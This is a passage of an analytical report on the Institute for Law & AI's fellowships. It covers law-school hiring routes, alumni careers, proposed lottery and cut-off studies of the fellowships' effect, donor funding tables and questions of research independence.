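American law schools hire professors mainly for their scholarship. They also consider grades, clerkships and references, but a candidate without a serious article has little chance of a tenure-track job. Practising lawyers seldom have time to write such an article. Many therefore spend one or two years in a fellowship or visiting assistant professorship, which gives them time to write but pays less than a law firm.

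Law school hiring begins in late summer, when candidates send out a CV, a research agenda and their articles. Schools hold short screening interviews in early autumn, then invite a few candidates for a full day that includes a job talk. The candidate presents a paper to the faculty for perhaps 20 minutes and answers questions for much longer, often from people who know the field better. The faculty then votes, and the person hired usually starts teaching the following August.

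The country has just under 200 accredited law schools, and many hire nobody new in a given year. A candidate usually has to be willing to move almost anywhere. Schools also tend to hire for particular courses, such as contracts or criminal law, so an AI specialist needs to be able to teach a basic subject as well.

Bradley followed the standard route. He earned a law degree at New York University and a doctorate in philosophy at Princeton. He also clerked for a federal appeals judge and held the Furman Fellowship, New York University's programme for future academics, according to USC Gould School of Law's *Colin Bradley*. The *Yale Law Journal* and the *Stanford Law Review* accepted the two articles he had worked on as an LPP fellow, and few candidates have even one article in journals of that rank.

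Bradley's appointment is a good result for LPP's fellowship as a place to write, but it did not add anyone to the field of AI law, because he works on constitutional law, private law and moral philosophy.

### LawAI's Academic Fellowship

LawAI now offers an Academic Fellowship designed for the academic job market. It lasts two years and pays $130,000 a year, and fellows spend most of their time on articles for law journals. Applications for the first round closed on 31 July 2026, so the fellowship has no alumni yet.

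Each fellow has a professor affiliated with LawAI as a mentor. Before fellows go on the job market, they get mock interviews and detailed comments on their applications. LawAI doesn't require them to teach, though it may help those who want teaching experience find a course at an affiliate's university. Fellows can work from anywhere but have to spend at least a month each year in Washington or Cambridge, and LawAI helps with travel, housing and childcare. They get at least $10,000 a year for conferences, job talks and other professional costs.

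Academic fellows get some unusual help with research. They can use paid editors and hire LawAI's seasonal fellows as research assistants, which would give a student a close look at how someone prepares for the academic job market. Academic fellows choose their own topics once hired. LawAI selects them partly by whether their interests match its own, but its list of interests is long and includes tax law, labour law and biosecurity.

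Fellows who want teaching jobs can have much less than the full two years to prepare their applications. A fellow who starts in October 2026 and wants to apply in autumn 2027 has about ten months to finish an article, place it with a journal and draft another paper for the job talk, because applications are due from August. Law reviews choose most of their articles around February and August, so a fellow who misses February will probably have to apply before the article is accepted.

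If the search succeeds, the new professor starts in August 2028, shortly before the fellowship ends. If it fails, the next search begins in autumn 2028, just as the salary stops, and any job from that search won't start until August 2029. LawAI may extend the fellowship for a third year, which would cover almost exactly that gap. But the extension depends on performance and LawAI's funding, so fellows can't count on it.

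LawAI may let fellows start as late as September 2027 if they are on the job market that autumn. They would have to apply with work they had already written, and would use the fellowship mainly to prepare for interviews and write their next article.

### Alabama's AI Risk Governance Fellow

The University of Alabama School of Law advertised a similar post in April 2026, in *AI Risk Governance Fellow* (2026). The fellow joins an AI initiative led by Yonathan Arbel, a professor there and a LawAI research affiliate. Candidates need a law degree or an equivalent, such as a doctorate in a related field. The school prefers recent graduates and early-career academics.

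University of Alabama School of Law's *Law Visiting Professorship* describes a 12-month contract that can be renewed once. The position can't lead to tenure at Alabama, but the school promises mentoring for candidates who want a permanent job elsewhere. The fellow researches subjects such as liability, administrative law or international coordination, and also teaches, organises academic events and helps with media work. The notice calls the salary "nationally competitive" but gives no figure.

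Renewal matters more at Alabama than a third year does at LawAI. A fellow who arrives in August 2026 on a one-year contract has to apply for permanent jobs almost immediately, before writing anything there. If the contract is renewed for a second year, the fellow can apply in August 2027 and start a new job when it ends. Candidates should ask the school how likely renewal is before they accept.

Someone with a good idea but no finished article would do better at LawAI, because teaching a course for the first time can take up most of a semester. Alabama would suit a candidate who has already published and needs to show that they can teach. Fellows there also have colleagues on the law faculty who can listen to a practice job talk and call friends at other schools. LawAI's affiliated professors can do the same, but they work at many universities, and a fellow may meet most of them only a few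 times a year.

A seasonal fellowship can't replace either post, but it lets a student find out early whether they enjoy writing articles. Several years later, they can apply for a longer fellowship with a publication and a mentor's reference.

### Academic careers outside American law schools

Several of the other academics in the table didn't need this route. Lior was already an assistant professor when she became a winter fellow, and returned to the same job. Thompson is an economist, and economics departments hire on their own schedule, usually making offers in winter or early spring for posts that begin in August. He may therefore have accepted the job at Mississippi before a summer fellowship started, although his public biography doesn't give the dates.

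Hattingh and Abungu chose doctorates. For lawyers trained outside the United States, this is often the best way into academia, since universities in Britain and much of Europe expect a doctorate and advertise posts one at a time. A doctorate takes three years or more, and the stipend is usually well below what LawAI pays its scholars. But a doctoral student has much longer than a fellow to develop one argument, and can keep working with a think tank. Abungu wrote on negligence and AI agents while a doctoral student and LawAI affiliate.

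Former fellows commonly stay in touch through such affiliations. The 12 research affiliates listed in LawAI's 2025 report included Abungu, Villalobos and Lior. Most of the 12 were law professors, who already have salaried jobs elsewhere.

### Programmes that former fellows started

At least two of the early fellows later organised activities for others. Abungu received grants to continue his work on longtermism, including a fellowship for exceptional students in Africa. He also spoke at LPP's 2022 Summer Institute about research on AI governance from a Global South perspective. The institute had participants from 18 countries, and one later wrote that meeting others from the Global South had motivated the group to work together.

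Amal Sethi organised a conference on longtermism and law with LPP in June 2022, a year after the fellowship. About 30 people attended, and *Verfassungsblog*, a German site on constitutional law, published some of their papers. One participant reported eight months later that comments at the conference had improved a paper on human rights and AI safety, which a journal of AI research had since accepted.

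Neither project would appear in a count of where alumni work, because organising it was not the alumni's main job. A fellowship for African students could still bring more people into the field than one former fellow's research career would, particularly from countries where few lawyers can afford an unpaid summer abroad.

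## Do the fellowships change careers?

The fellowships probably change some people's careers, but nobody has measured how many. LawAI and the earlier Legal Priorities Project (LPP) have published ratings and comments from participants, but no comparison with similar applicants who didn't get in. Outsiders therefore can't tell which alumni would have reached the same jobs anyway.

### What participants told the organisers

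Participants have rated the programmes very highly.

| Programme | Participants | What they rated | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| LPP fellowship, 2020 | 6 | Enjoyment | 6.8 out of 7 |
| LPP fellowship, 2020 | 6 | Whether they would recommend it | 7 out of 7 |
| LPP fellowship, 2021 | 15 | Whether they were glad to have taken part | 4.5 out of 5 |
| LPP Summer Institute, 2022 | 35 | How likely they were to recommend it | 9.1 out of 10 |
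| LawAI summer fellowship (EU Law), 2025 | Not published | How likely they were to recommend it | 9.6, presumably out of 10 |

The Legal Priorities Project collected its ratings anonymously, straight after each programme. Anonymity makes honest answers more likely, but people tend to feel most positive about a programme just as it ends. The questions and scales also changed between years, so the scores can't show whether the fellowship improved. For 2025, LawAI gives a score for only one of its three tracks and doesn't say how many fellows answered.

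Good ratings are evidence that LawAI treats its fellows well, but they are weak evidence about whether the fellowship changes careers. A fellow can love the summer and still take the job they had already planned to take, while one who dislikes it can decide that research doesn't suit them and choose a different career.

The 2021 fellows also rated parts of the programme on a scale from −1 (harmful) to 2 (very valuable). A session on LPP's theory of change (its account of how legal research would reduce risk) and a series of talks each scored 1.67. Calls with LPP's researchers scored 1.63, the closing event 1.60 and calls with other fellows 1.55. The order means little because, with at most 15 people answering, two could have reversed it by each moving one step on the scale. The scores suggest that fellows valued meeting people about as much as being taught.

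Some fellows have described a change in their plans. One 2021 fellow had felt bound to the field of their doctorate but now saw other careers open to them. Julius Hattingh was "quite confident" that the 2025 fellowship had changed their career trajectory. Hattingh had almost certainly arranged their Yale doctorate before that summer, so any change must be to their research or to what they do after the degree.

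LPP's best evidence comes from its 2022 Summer Institute, not from a fellowship. Four months after the event, LPP asked participants what positive outcomes they could trace to the week and published seven answers. One person had declined an offer from a corporate law firm and was looking for policy work. Another had become a research assistant to a barrister and a professor, and a third had started a working group on law and AI. Straight after the event, one participant had written that it gave them the confidence to leave a corporate law path. The answers were anonymous, so this may be the person who later declined the offer.

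Turning down a job is much better evidence than a high rating, because the person gives something up. But the Legal Priorities Project (LPP) asked only about positive outcomes and chose which answers to print. Four months was also too short to learn whether the person who turned down the law firm found a policy job. In its review of 2022, LPP listed as a problem that it had lacked the capacity to follow up more closely with participants and other applicants. The other applicants matter most, because they could have shown what happens to people who don't attend.

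### Why alumni jobs can mislead

Fellowships go to people with strong records and a clear interest in AI policy, who are the most likely to find work in the field without help. A fellowship's effect is the difference between what its fellows did and what they would have done without it.

Suppose 10 of a programme's 20 fellows (50%) go on to work in AI policy, as do 35% of equally strong applicants whom the programme rejected. Then about seven of the fellows would have entered the field anyway, and the fellowship made the difference for about three, an effect of 15 percentage points rather than 50. If 50% of the rejected applicants had also entered AI policy, the programme would have had the same list of successful alumni but no effect on how many fellows entered the field.

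The effect could still be large. *Announcing the EU Tech Policy Fellowship*, written by the organisers of a similar programme, says that many good candidates never apply for policy jobs because they lack contacts, confidence or practice at applying. It adds that a stipend lets people try the work who couldn't otherwise afford to. A fellowship can also lead straight to an employer. Talos, an AI policy fellowship in Europe, reports that many of its partner organisations consider it their best way to recruit full-time staff, though it says this in a fundraising appeal. For a future professor such as Colin Bradley, the useful result is a publication.

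The fellowship's effect may have differed even between the two 2021 fellows whom LPP later hired. Matthijs Maas already knew AI governance and might well have got the job without the fellowship. José Jaime Villalobos came from international law, so the summer fellowship more plausibly made the difference for him.

There are also good reasons to expect a small effect. A strong applicant whom LawAI rejects can apply to GovAI or IAPS. Of the more than 600 people from nine fellowships covered in Clay's *Where do AI safety fellows go?*, 21.5% had done at least one other fellowship. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) cites a survey by MATS, a large AI safety research fellowship, in which 30% of alumni said they would have come without a stipend. People that determined would probably have kept looking for a way into the field if they had been rejected.

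The fellowship probably matters most to lawyers from outside the field, and least to those already established in it, such as Anat Lior. A fellowship that prefers applicants who already know its ideas, as LPP's 2022 institute may have done, will therefore favour people who need it less.

Fellows can only guess how much a fellowship changed their careers, because they can't observe what they would have done without it. One alumnus quoted in ERA's *Alumni outcomes* credits the programme with "a big counterfactual impact", and may be right. A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, which funds such programmes, writes in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* that the funder's surveys and its conversations with people working on AI risk point to large effects. But those people also have to guess what they would otherwise have done, and they can't speak for former fellows who left the field.

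### Studies with a comparison group

No published study compares the fellows of an AI law or governance programme with similar people who did not get a place. Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist, checked 17 AI safety talent programmes, including ERA and Talos but not LawAI. None had published a comparison group or followed up its rejected applicants. Only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims. Without that rate, a reader can't tell whether it was mainly the successful alumni who replied.

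The closest evidence comes from American fellowships that place people in government jobs. In *Getting Your Foot in the Door*, Linos, Sciepura and Wall (2025) followed 2,141 people from four programmes, some of them fellows and the rest finalists who did not become fellows. One of the programmes, the Public Rights Project, places lawyers. The researchers used job histories from public professional profiles to compare how the two groups' careers changed after they applied. For example, if government employment rose from 10% to 70% among fellows and from 10% to 40% among finalists, the estimated effect would be 30 percentage points.

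The study found that fellows were 30 percentage points more likely than finalists who missed out to work in government in the year after the fellowship. The gap then shrank but lasted at least eight years. The unsuccessful finalists were just as likely to have a job, but more of them worked in universities, professional services such as law, and private companies. Even so, 57% of them worked in government at some point in the following years, so a programme that counted every fellow in government as its own success would have greatly exaggerated its effect.

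LawAI's effect on government employment is probably much smaller than 30 points. Fellows in the four programmes spent one or two years inside an agency, which could sometimes hire them directly afterwards. In an interview with Harvard Kennedy School, Linos attributed the result more to access than to motivation, because ordinary government hiring is slow and confusing and a fellowship offers a simpler way in. LawAI's seasonal fellows spend ten weeks at a think tank, and anyone who then wants a government job still has to go through ordinary hiring. Still, the study shows that a fellowship can have a lasting effect on people who were already keen, and that researchers can measure it without running an experiment.

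### A test that LawAI could run

If LawAI has kept its interview scores, it could start by comparing the careers of past fellows who only just got in with those of finalists who only just missed. Interviewers can't reliably rank candidates who are that close, so the two groups should be nearly equal in ability. Thomas-Walters recommends this design because it uses existing records and changes nobody's chance of a place. LawAI would need the applicants' consent, or another legal basis, to use their scores for research.

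A lottery would give a clearer answer. LawAI could admit its strongest finalists as usual, then identify perhaps 20 near-equal candidates for the last 10 places and choose among them at random. The candidates who won and lost the lottery would then differ only by chance. Legal education has a precedent. In *Educational Debt Burden and Career Choice*, Field (2009) studied an experiment at New York University's law school, which used a lottery to assign each student one of two equally valuable aid packages to learn how debt affects career choice.

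The difficulty is finding enough people to study. The figures below assume that 35% of finalists without a place enter AI policy, and that the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5% significance level.

| True effect | Fellows who enter AI policy | People needed in each group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 points | 65% | 43 | 86 |
| 15 points | 50% | 170 | 340 |
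| 10 points | 45% | 376 | 752 |
| 5 points | 40% | 1,471 | 2,942 |

If LawAI drew lots among 40 finalists a year, it would need nine years to reach 340. Four fellowships of that size could reach it together in three. Past cohorts are far too small to use alone. With 15 fellows and 15 finalists, a measured difference of 15 points would have a margin of error of about 35 points. Comparing people on either side of a cut-off usually takes more people than a lottery, because researchers also have to account for success rising with interview score.

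Some finalists who lose the draw will get in the following year. The researchers should still count them in the group that lost, because moving the most persistent people into the other group would bias the comparison. If a fifth of the losers later became fellows and benefited equally, the measured effect would fall from 15 points to 12, and the study would need about 535 people. Other losers will go to GovAI or IAPS, so a test run by LawAI alone would measure how much its fellowship adds beyond the alternatives. That is useful for LawAI but understates what all the fellowships achieve together.

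LawAI should define success before anyone looks at the results, for example as a paid job mainly concerned with AI law or policy. It also needs to wait longer than most fellowships before checking careers. Thomas-Walters suggests checking 18 months after the admission decision, but a student who joins LawAI in summer 2027, after the first year of law school, will only be starting the third year by then. If the student then clerks for a judge for a year, they won't be free to take another job until 2030. An earlier check could still record whether the student had chosen a clerkship, a law firm or another fellowship.

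Public profiles would show many of the outcomes but would miss some company lawyers and junior officials. A commenter on the audit proposed paying rejected applicants $50 each to answer a survey. For 340 people, that would cost $17,000, less than LawAI pays one US fellow for a summer.

Ryan Kidd of MATS objected to the lottery in a reply to another commenter on the audit. He argued that mentors volunteer their time and want to choose the best people, and that the field can't accept weaker cohorts when it has only a few years to prepare for very powerful AI. LawAI could address the first objection by letting a mentor approve every candidate before the draw. The second objection is weak if the candidates really are nearly equal, and it doesn't apply to a study of past finalists, which wouldn't change who is selected.

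A more serious limitation is that neither test covers the strongest candidates, whom LawAI would always admit. Another commenter, who had rated applicants for similar programmes, expected the best three people in a group of 15 to achieve more than the other 12 combined. Thomas-Walters answered that such people are also the most likely to succeed without a fellowship. Both could be right. LawAI could use a test of borderline candidates to decide whether to add ten places, but not to determine whether the whole programme is worth its cost.

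Rejection may also change careers. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* argues that better rejection letters, with advice on what to try next, would stop some people dropping out of the field. If rejection without advice drives good finalists away, comparing fellows with rejected finalists would overstate the fellowship's benefit. LawAI could reduce the problem by telling finalists how close they came.

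Even a perfect lottery would not show whether employers end up with better staff. If the European AI Office hires a former LawAI scholar instead of an equally good lawyer with no link to LawAI, the scholar's career has changed but the office is no better staffed. Thomas-Walters suggests asking hiring managers what they would have done if the successful candidate hadn't applied. LawAI already knows where five of its alumni were going, so it could ask the AI Office this now.

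## Who pays for the fellowships, and is the research independent?

Philanthropic donors pay for nearly all of LawAI's work, including its fellowships, and the public can't trace most of the money LawAI received in 2024 to a named person or foundation. Grant records and LawAI's own reports contain no sign that a donor has changed a fellow's conclusions, though such documents would be unlikely to record it. Donors more likely influence which questions get studied and who studies them.

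### Where the money comes from

According to its annual report, LawAI spent $5.1 million in 2025, about 71% of it on staff. The remaining roughly $1.5 million covered seasonal fellows' pay, events, offices, contractors and other costs. LawAI doesn't report fellows' pay separately, and it thanks its donors without naming them.

Public grant records identify some of the funders. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, recommended $75,000 specifically for the Legal Priorities Project (LPP) summer fellowship, which would have paid seven fellows at the $10,000 stipend LPP offered in 2023. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, has given LPP more. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2022-H2 S-Process Recommendations* lists $115,000 from Tallinn for LPP, and Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) lists another $302,900. Grantable, a site that compiles tax filings, lists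 several other donors.

The same people and foundations support other programmes. Good Ventures, which funds many of Open Philanthropy's grants, lists $846,265 for the Vista Institute. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* includes GovAI, IAPS and ILINA, but not LawAI. ILINA is an African programme that the former fellow Cecil Abungu started.

| Donor | Recipient | Amount | Year | Purpose |
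|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective Ventures Foundation USA | LPP | $135,000 | 2021 | General support |
| Jaan Tallinn | LPP | $115,000 | 2022 | General support |
| Jaan Tallinn | LPP | $302,900 | 2023 | General support |
| Open Philanthropy | LPP | $170,000 | Not given | General support |
| Open Philanthropy | LPP | $75,000 | 2024 | Summer fellowship |
| National Philanthropic Trust | LawAI | $4,974,689 | 2024 | "International" |
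| Vanguard Charitable | LawAI | $245,000 | 2024 | General |
| Future of Life Institute | LawAI | $15,000 | 2024 | Research on global institutions |
| Open Philanthropy | Vista Institute | $846,265 | Not given | Running costs and field-building |
| Jaan Tallinn | GovAI | $756,000, of which $696,000 depends on matching gifts | 2025 | General support |
| Jaan Tallinn | IAPS | $572,000, of which $300,000 depends on matching gifts | 2025 | General support |
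| Jaan Tallinn | ILINA | $369,000 | 2025 | General support |

LawAI's largest grant is the hardest to trace to a donor because it came through National Philanthropic Trust, which manages donor-advised funds. A donor pays money into such a fund, takes the tax deduction and later recommends who should receive the money. Tax filings then list the trust instead of the donor. Vanguard Charitable works the same way. Together they supplied about two-thirds of the $7.7 million in contributions that ProPublica shows for 2024, though their accounting years may not match LawAI's exactly. LawAI may well know whether the $5 million came from one person or several, but readers of its research don't.

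In its 2022 review, the Legal Priorities Project (LPP) acknowledged that it had relied mainly on large effective altruist grantmakers and said it wanted to avoid depending on one or a few donors. It had just seen a large donor collapse. The American Bankruptcy Institute reported that the staff of FTX's Future Fund resigned on 11 November 2022, the day FTX filed for bankruptcy, and warned that the fund would probably not honour its commitments. Contributions to LPP fell by 40% in 2023, and it ended that year with net assets of $226,000, enough for about ten weeks of spending.

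LawAI had net assets of $6.0 million at the end of 2024, more than it spent in 2025. If most of that money is free of conditions, LawAI could lose its largest donor and still have a year to find another. That would make it easier for LawAI to risk annoying a donor than for an organisation with only ten weeks of money.

### Donors with strong views on AI risk

Most of the publicly named donors believe that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Open Philanthropy made its fellowship grant under a programme on "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence". The Future of Life Institute paid for research on global institutions and also campaigns for new ones. Tallinn, a past LawAI donor, was an early investor in Anthropic, a company that LawAI's proposals would regulate.

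Such donors can shape research without editing anyone's paper, by choosing an organisation whose staff already share their concerns and then leaving it alone. Fellows may then write whatever they like about how to regulate the most capable models, while far fewer people are paid to ask whether those models need special rules at all. This affects the choice of topic more than the interpretation of law. Anyone can check a fellow's reading of Article 52 of the AI Act against the text, but nobody can check a decision to study catastrophic risk instead of, say, bias in hiring software in the same way.

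There is real disagreement within these limits. Gabriel Weil and Ketan Ramakrishnan, who have both written for LawAI, disagree about whether developers should face strict liability or negligence. LawAI is worried about rogue AI, but its annual report still featured Henry Thompson's fellowship project on misaligned agents, which reached a fairly reassuring conclusion.

The best-known criticism of this kind of funding concerns a different programme. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Critics feared that the fellows would turn lawmakers' attention from present harms to speculative catastrophes, and to licensing rules that would favour the leading AI companies. Horizon describes itself as nonpartisan and says it doesn't tell fellows which policies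 to support. Politico showed who paid the fellows and where they worked, which is a good reason for disclosure, but it didn't show that any fellow changed a bill to suit a donor.

The objection to Horizon applies less strongly to LawAI's seasonal fellows, because donors don't pay them while they work in government. But donors do hope the fellows will have influence later. Founders Pledge's *Institute for Law & AI (LawAI)* recommends giving to LawAI partly because lawyers it trained "have gone on to positions of policy influence", which is the kind of influence Horizon's critics object to.

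### Choosing people who already agree

LawAI used to openly seek fellows with a particular outlook. In its 2023 call, it invited people considering using their careers to reduce existential risks, particularly from AI. In 2024, it wanted students and postdocs who hoped to build careers reducing the dangers of transformative AI. In its 2027 call for EU Law fellows, it asks only for an interest in AI law and policy, although the recorded interview still covers applicants' views on how AI will develop.

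LawAI is more explicit in its call for academic fellows. It expects AI to change society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and asks whether a candidate's research interests "seem well-scoped to address changes of this magnitude". A good scholar who expects AI to have a much smaller effect would struggle to meet that criterion.

An employer may reasonably hire people who care about its subject. But when most of LawAI's fellows agree that AI will be transformative, their agreement is weak evidence that it will be, because LawAI selected for that belief.

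### Paid advice and ties to companies

LawAI advises governments, nonprofits and companies, sometimes for a fee. Its tax filings show no income from services in 2022, $92,650 in 2023 and $151,273 in 2024. The filings don't break this income down, but it is probably mostly from consulting, since LPP first mentioned plans to offer consulting in its review of 2022. Service income made up 1.9% of revenue in 2024, so LawAI could have dropped any client without much financial trouble.

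A client's interest in the research matters as well as the amount it pays. Suppose an AI company pays LawAI for advice on complying with SB 53 while a fellow in the same office drafts an amendment to make SB 53 stricter. The fellow might soften the draft out of consideration for colleagues, or might learn something in confidence that the paper should include. LawAI tells EU Law fellows in its 2027 call that they may help advise governments and private organisations, so a seasonal fellow could face this conflict. LawAI could deal with most of the problem by stating in each publication whether a client has an interest in the subject.

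LawAI's board once had closer ties to industry than it does now. At the start of 2023, two of its five directors, Cullen O'Keefe and Jade Leung, worked at OpenAI. Both left the board that September, and O'Keefe later became LawAI's director of research. The four directors named in the 2025 report are three academics and a researcher at GovAI.

### The Code of Practice and the European AI Office

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is the clearest case of several of these concerns arising together. LawAI's director, Christoph Winter, advised the European AI Office on legal aspects of the code's Safety and Security chapter, a role LawAI calls "unique". The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) credits the code to 13 independent experts, with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders. The Commission says the AI Office selected the chairs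 and vice-chairs who led the drafting groups.

Winter was therefore one adviser in a large process, but someone who advises the regulator directly can have more effect than a stakeholder who sends in comments. LawAI's annual report doesn't explain how the office chose Winter, whether it paid for the advice or which conflict-of-interest rules applied. The report also doesn't describe what Winter recommended, so readers can't use it to compare the advice with the final text. These omissions aren't evidence of misconduct, and the Commission may have records that answer these questions.

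LawAI reports that the AI Office has hired five of its alumni. Two of them started there in the year the code appeared. In July 2025 Winter urged the European Parliament to strengthen the office, which would give it more money to hire people with the training LawAI provides. LawAI is also publishing a commentary on the law that the office enforces.

Few lawyers know these rules well, which is a good innocent explanation for why the same people would advise on them, write about them and apply for jobs enforcing them. But an official at the office may have to decide whether a company's reading of the AI Act is better than one published by the official's former employer. EU staff rules bar officials from handling matters in which a personal interest would impair their independence, and a past job at a think tank doesn't obviously count as such an interest. The office could avoid most suspicion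 by publishing the terms on which outsiders advise it and keeping recent LawAI alumni out of decisions about hiring the organization.

### What LawAI promises its academic fellows

LawAI makes its strongest guarantees of independence to academic fellows. It promises not to let external funders direct or veto their research, or influence who becomes a fellow. Fellows choose their own questions, methods and conclusions, and can ignore LawAI's suggestions. They don't need its approval to submit articles to journals. They don't have to do consulting, and can ask LawAI not to approach them about it. LawAI encourages them to criticise its positions and those of its funders.

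The promises have some gaps. The ban on influence over hiring covers only external funders, and LawAI discloses in a footnote that some employees who may influence hiring have donated to it. Fellows also sign a confidentiality agreement that exempts their scholarship only if it contains no confidential LawAI information. A fellow who does consulting could therefore have to leave relevant facts out of an article, which is a good reason to decline consulting work. Because LawAI grants a third year partly on performance, a fellow who hopes for one may also hesitate to criticize LawAI's best-known ideas.

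The call doesn't name anyone outside the think tank to whom a fellow could complain about a broken promise. It also doesn't name the philanthropic funders behind the post, so a law school's hiring committee can't tell whether an article favours one of them. Its commitments are still unusually clear for a think tank, and a fellow could cite them in a dispute.

However, these protections apply only after LawAI has hired a fellow, and LawAI considers research interests when hiring. A fellow is free to conclude that AI needs no special regulation, but someone who already held that view would have been less likely to get the post.

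The call for EU Law seasonal fellows contains none of these guarantees. The team's priorities shape the choice of project and the type of output, and LawAI expects projects to fit its mission, as it does for Legal Frontiers. Some control makes sense in a ten-week post, because a fellow who helps with a staff report can't expect to decide its conclusions, and a mentor's criticism is much of what the fellow came for. But LawAI could promise seasonal fellows that funders have no say over articles under the fellows' own names, and that fellows can publish them without approval. It would give up almost nothing by doing so.

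### Universities, advocacy groups and law firms

A university post protects a researcher's independence mainly when the researcher has tenure, because the school can't dismiss a tenured professor for reaching an unwelcome conclusion. Short-term fellows don't have tenure. The AI Risk Governance Fellow at the University of Alabama, for instance, works on a 12-month contract and needs the school's goodwill to renew it.

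University research can depend on the same donors. The Future Fund awarded more than $13 million to university-linked projects before it collapsed. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $311,000 for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, whose director, Robert Trager, sits on LawAI's board. If a donor withdrew, a LawAI researcher might be out of work, whereas a professor at the Oxford initiative would lose a project.

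Public-interest groups also rely on foundations, though often ones with different priorities. The Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists $500,000 for the AI Now Institute to study accountability for AI's effects on labour, climate and government. It lists the same amount for the Center for Democracy and Technology to advance civil rights through advocacy and work with legislators and regulators. These grants also fund work on particular concerns, so a lawyer at either group would probably find it as awkward to argue that bias matters less than catastrophe as a LawAI fellow would to argue the reverse.

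Lawyers who sue AI companies face a different limit on their independence. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, the nonprofit that sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, was due to receive $150,000 from Tallinn in the 2025 round, a third of it dependent on matching gifts. The AI Fellow at Loevy + Loevy works for a private firm and doesn't need a philanthropist's approval, but has to argue for the firm's clients. A judge expects that and hears the other side, but a legislator who reads a think tank's memo may have no opposing memo to compare it with, and so has more need to know who paid for it.
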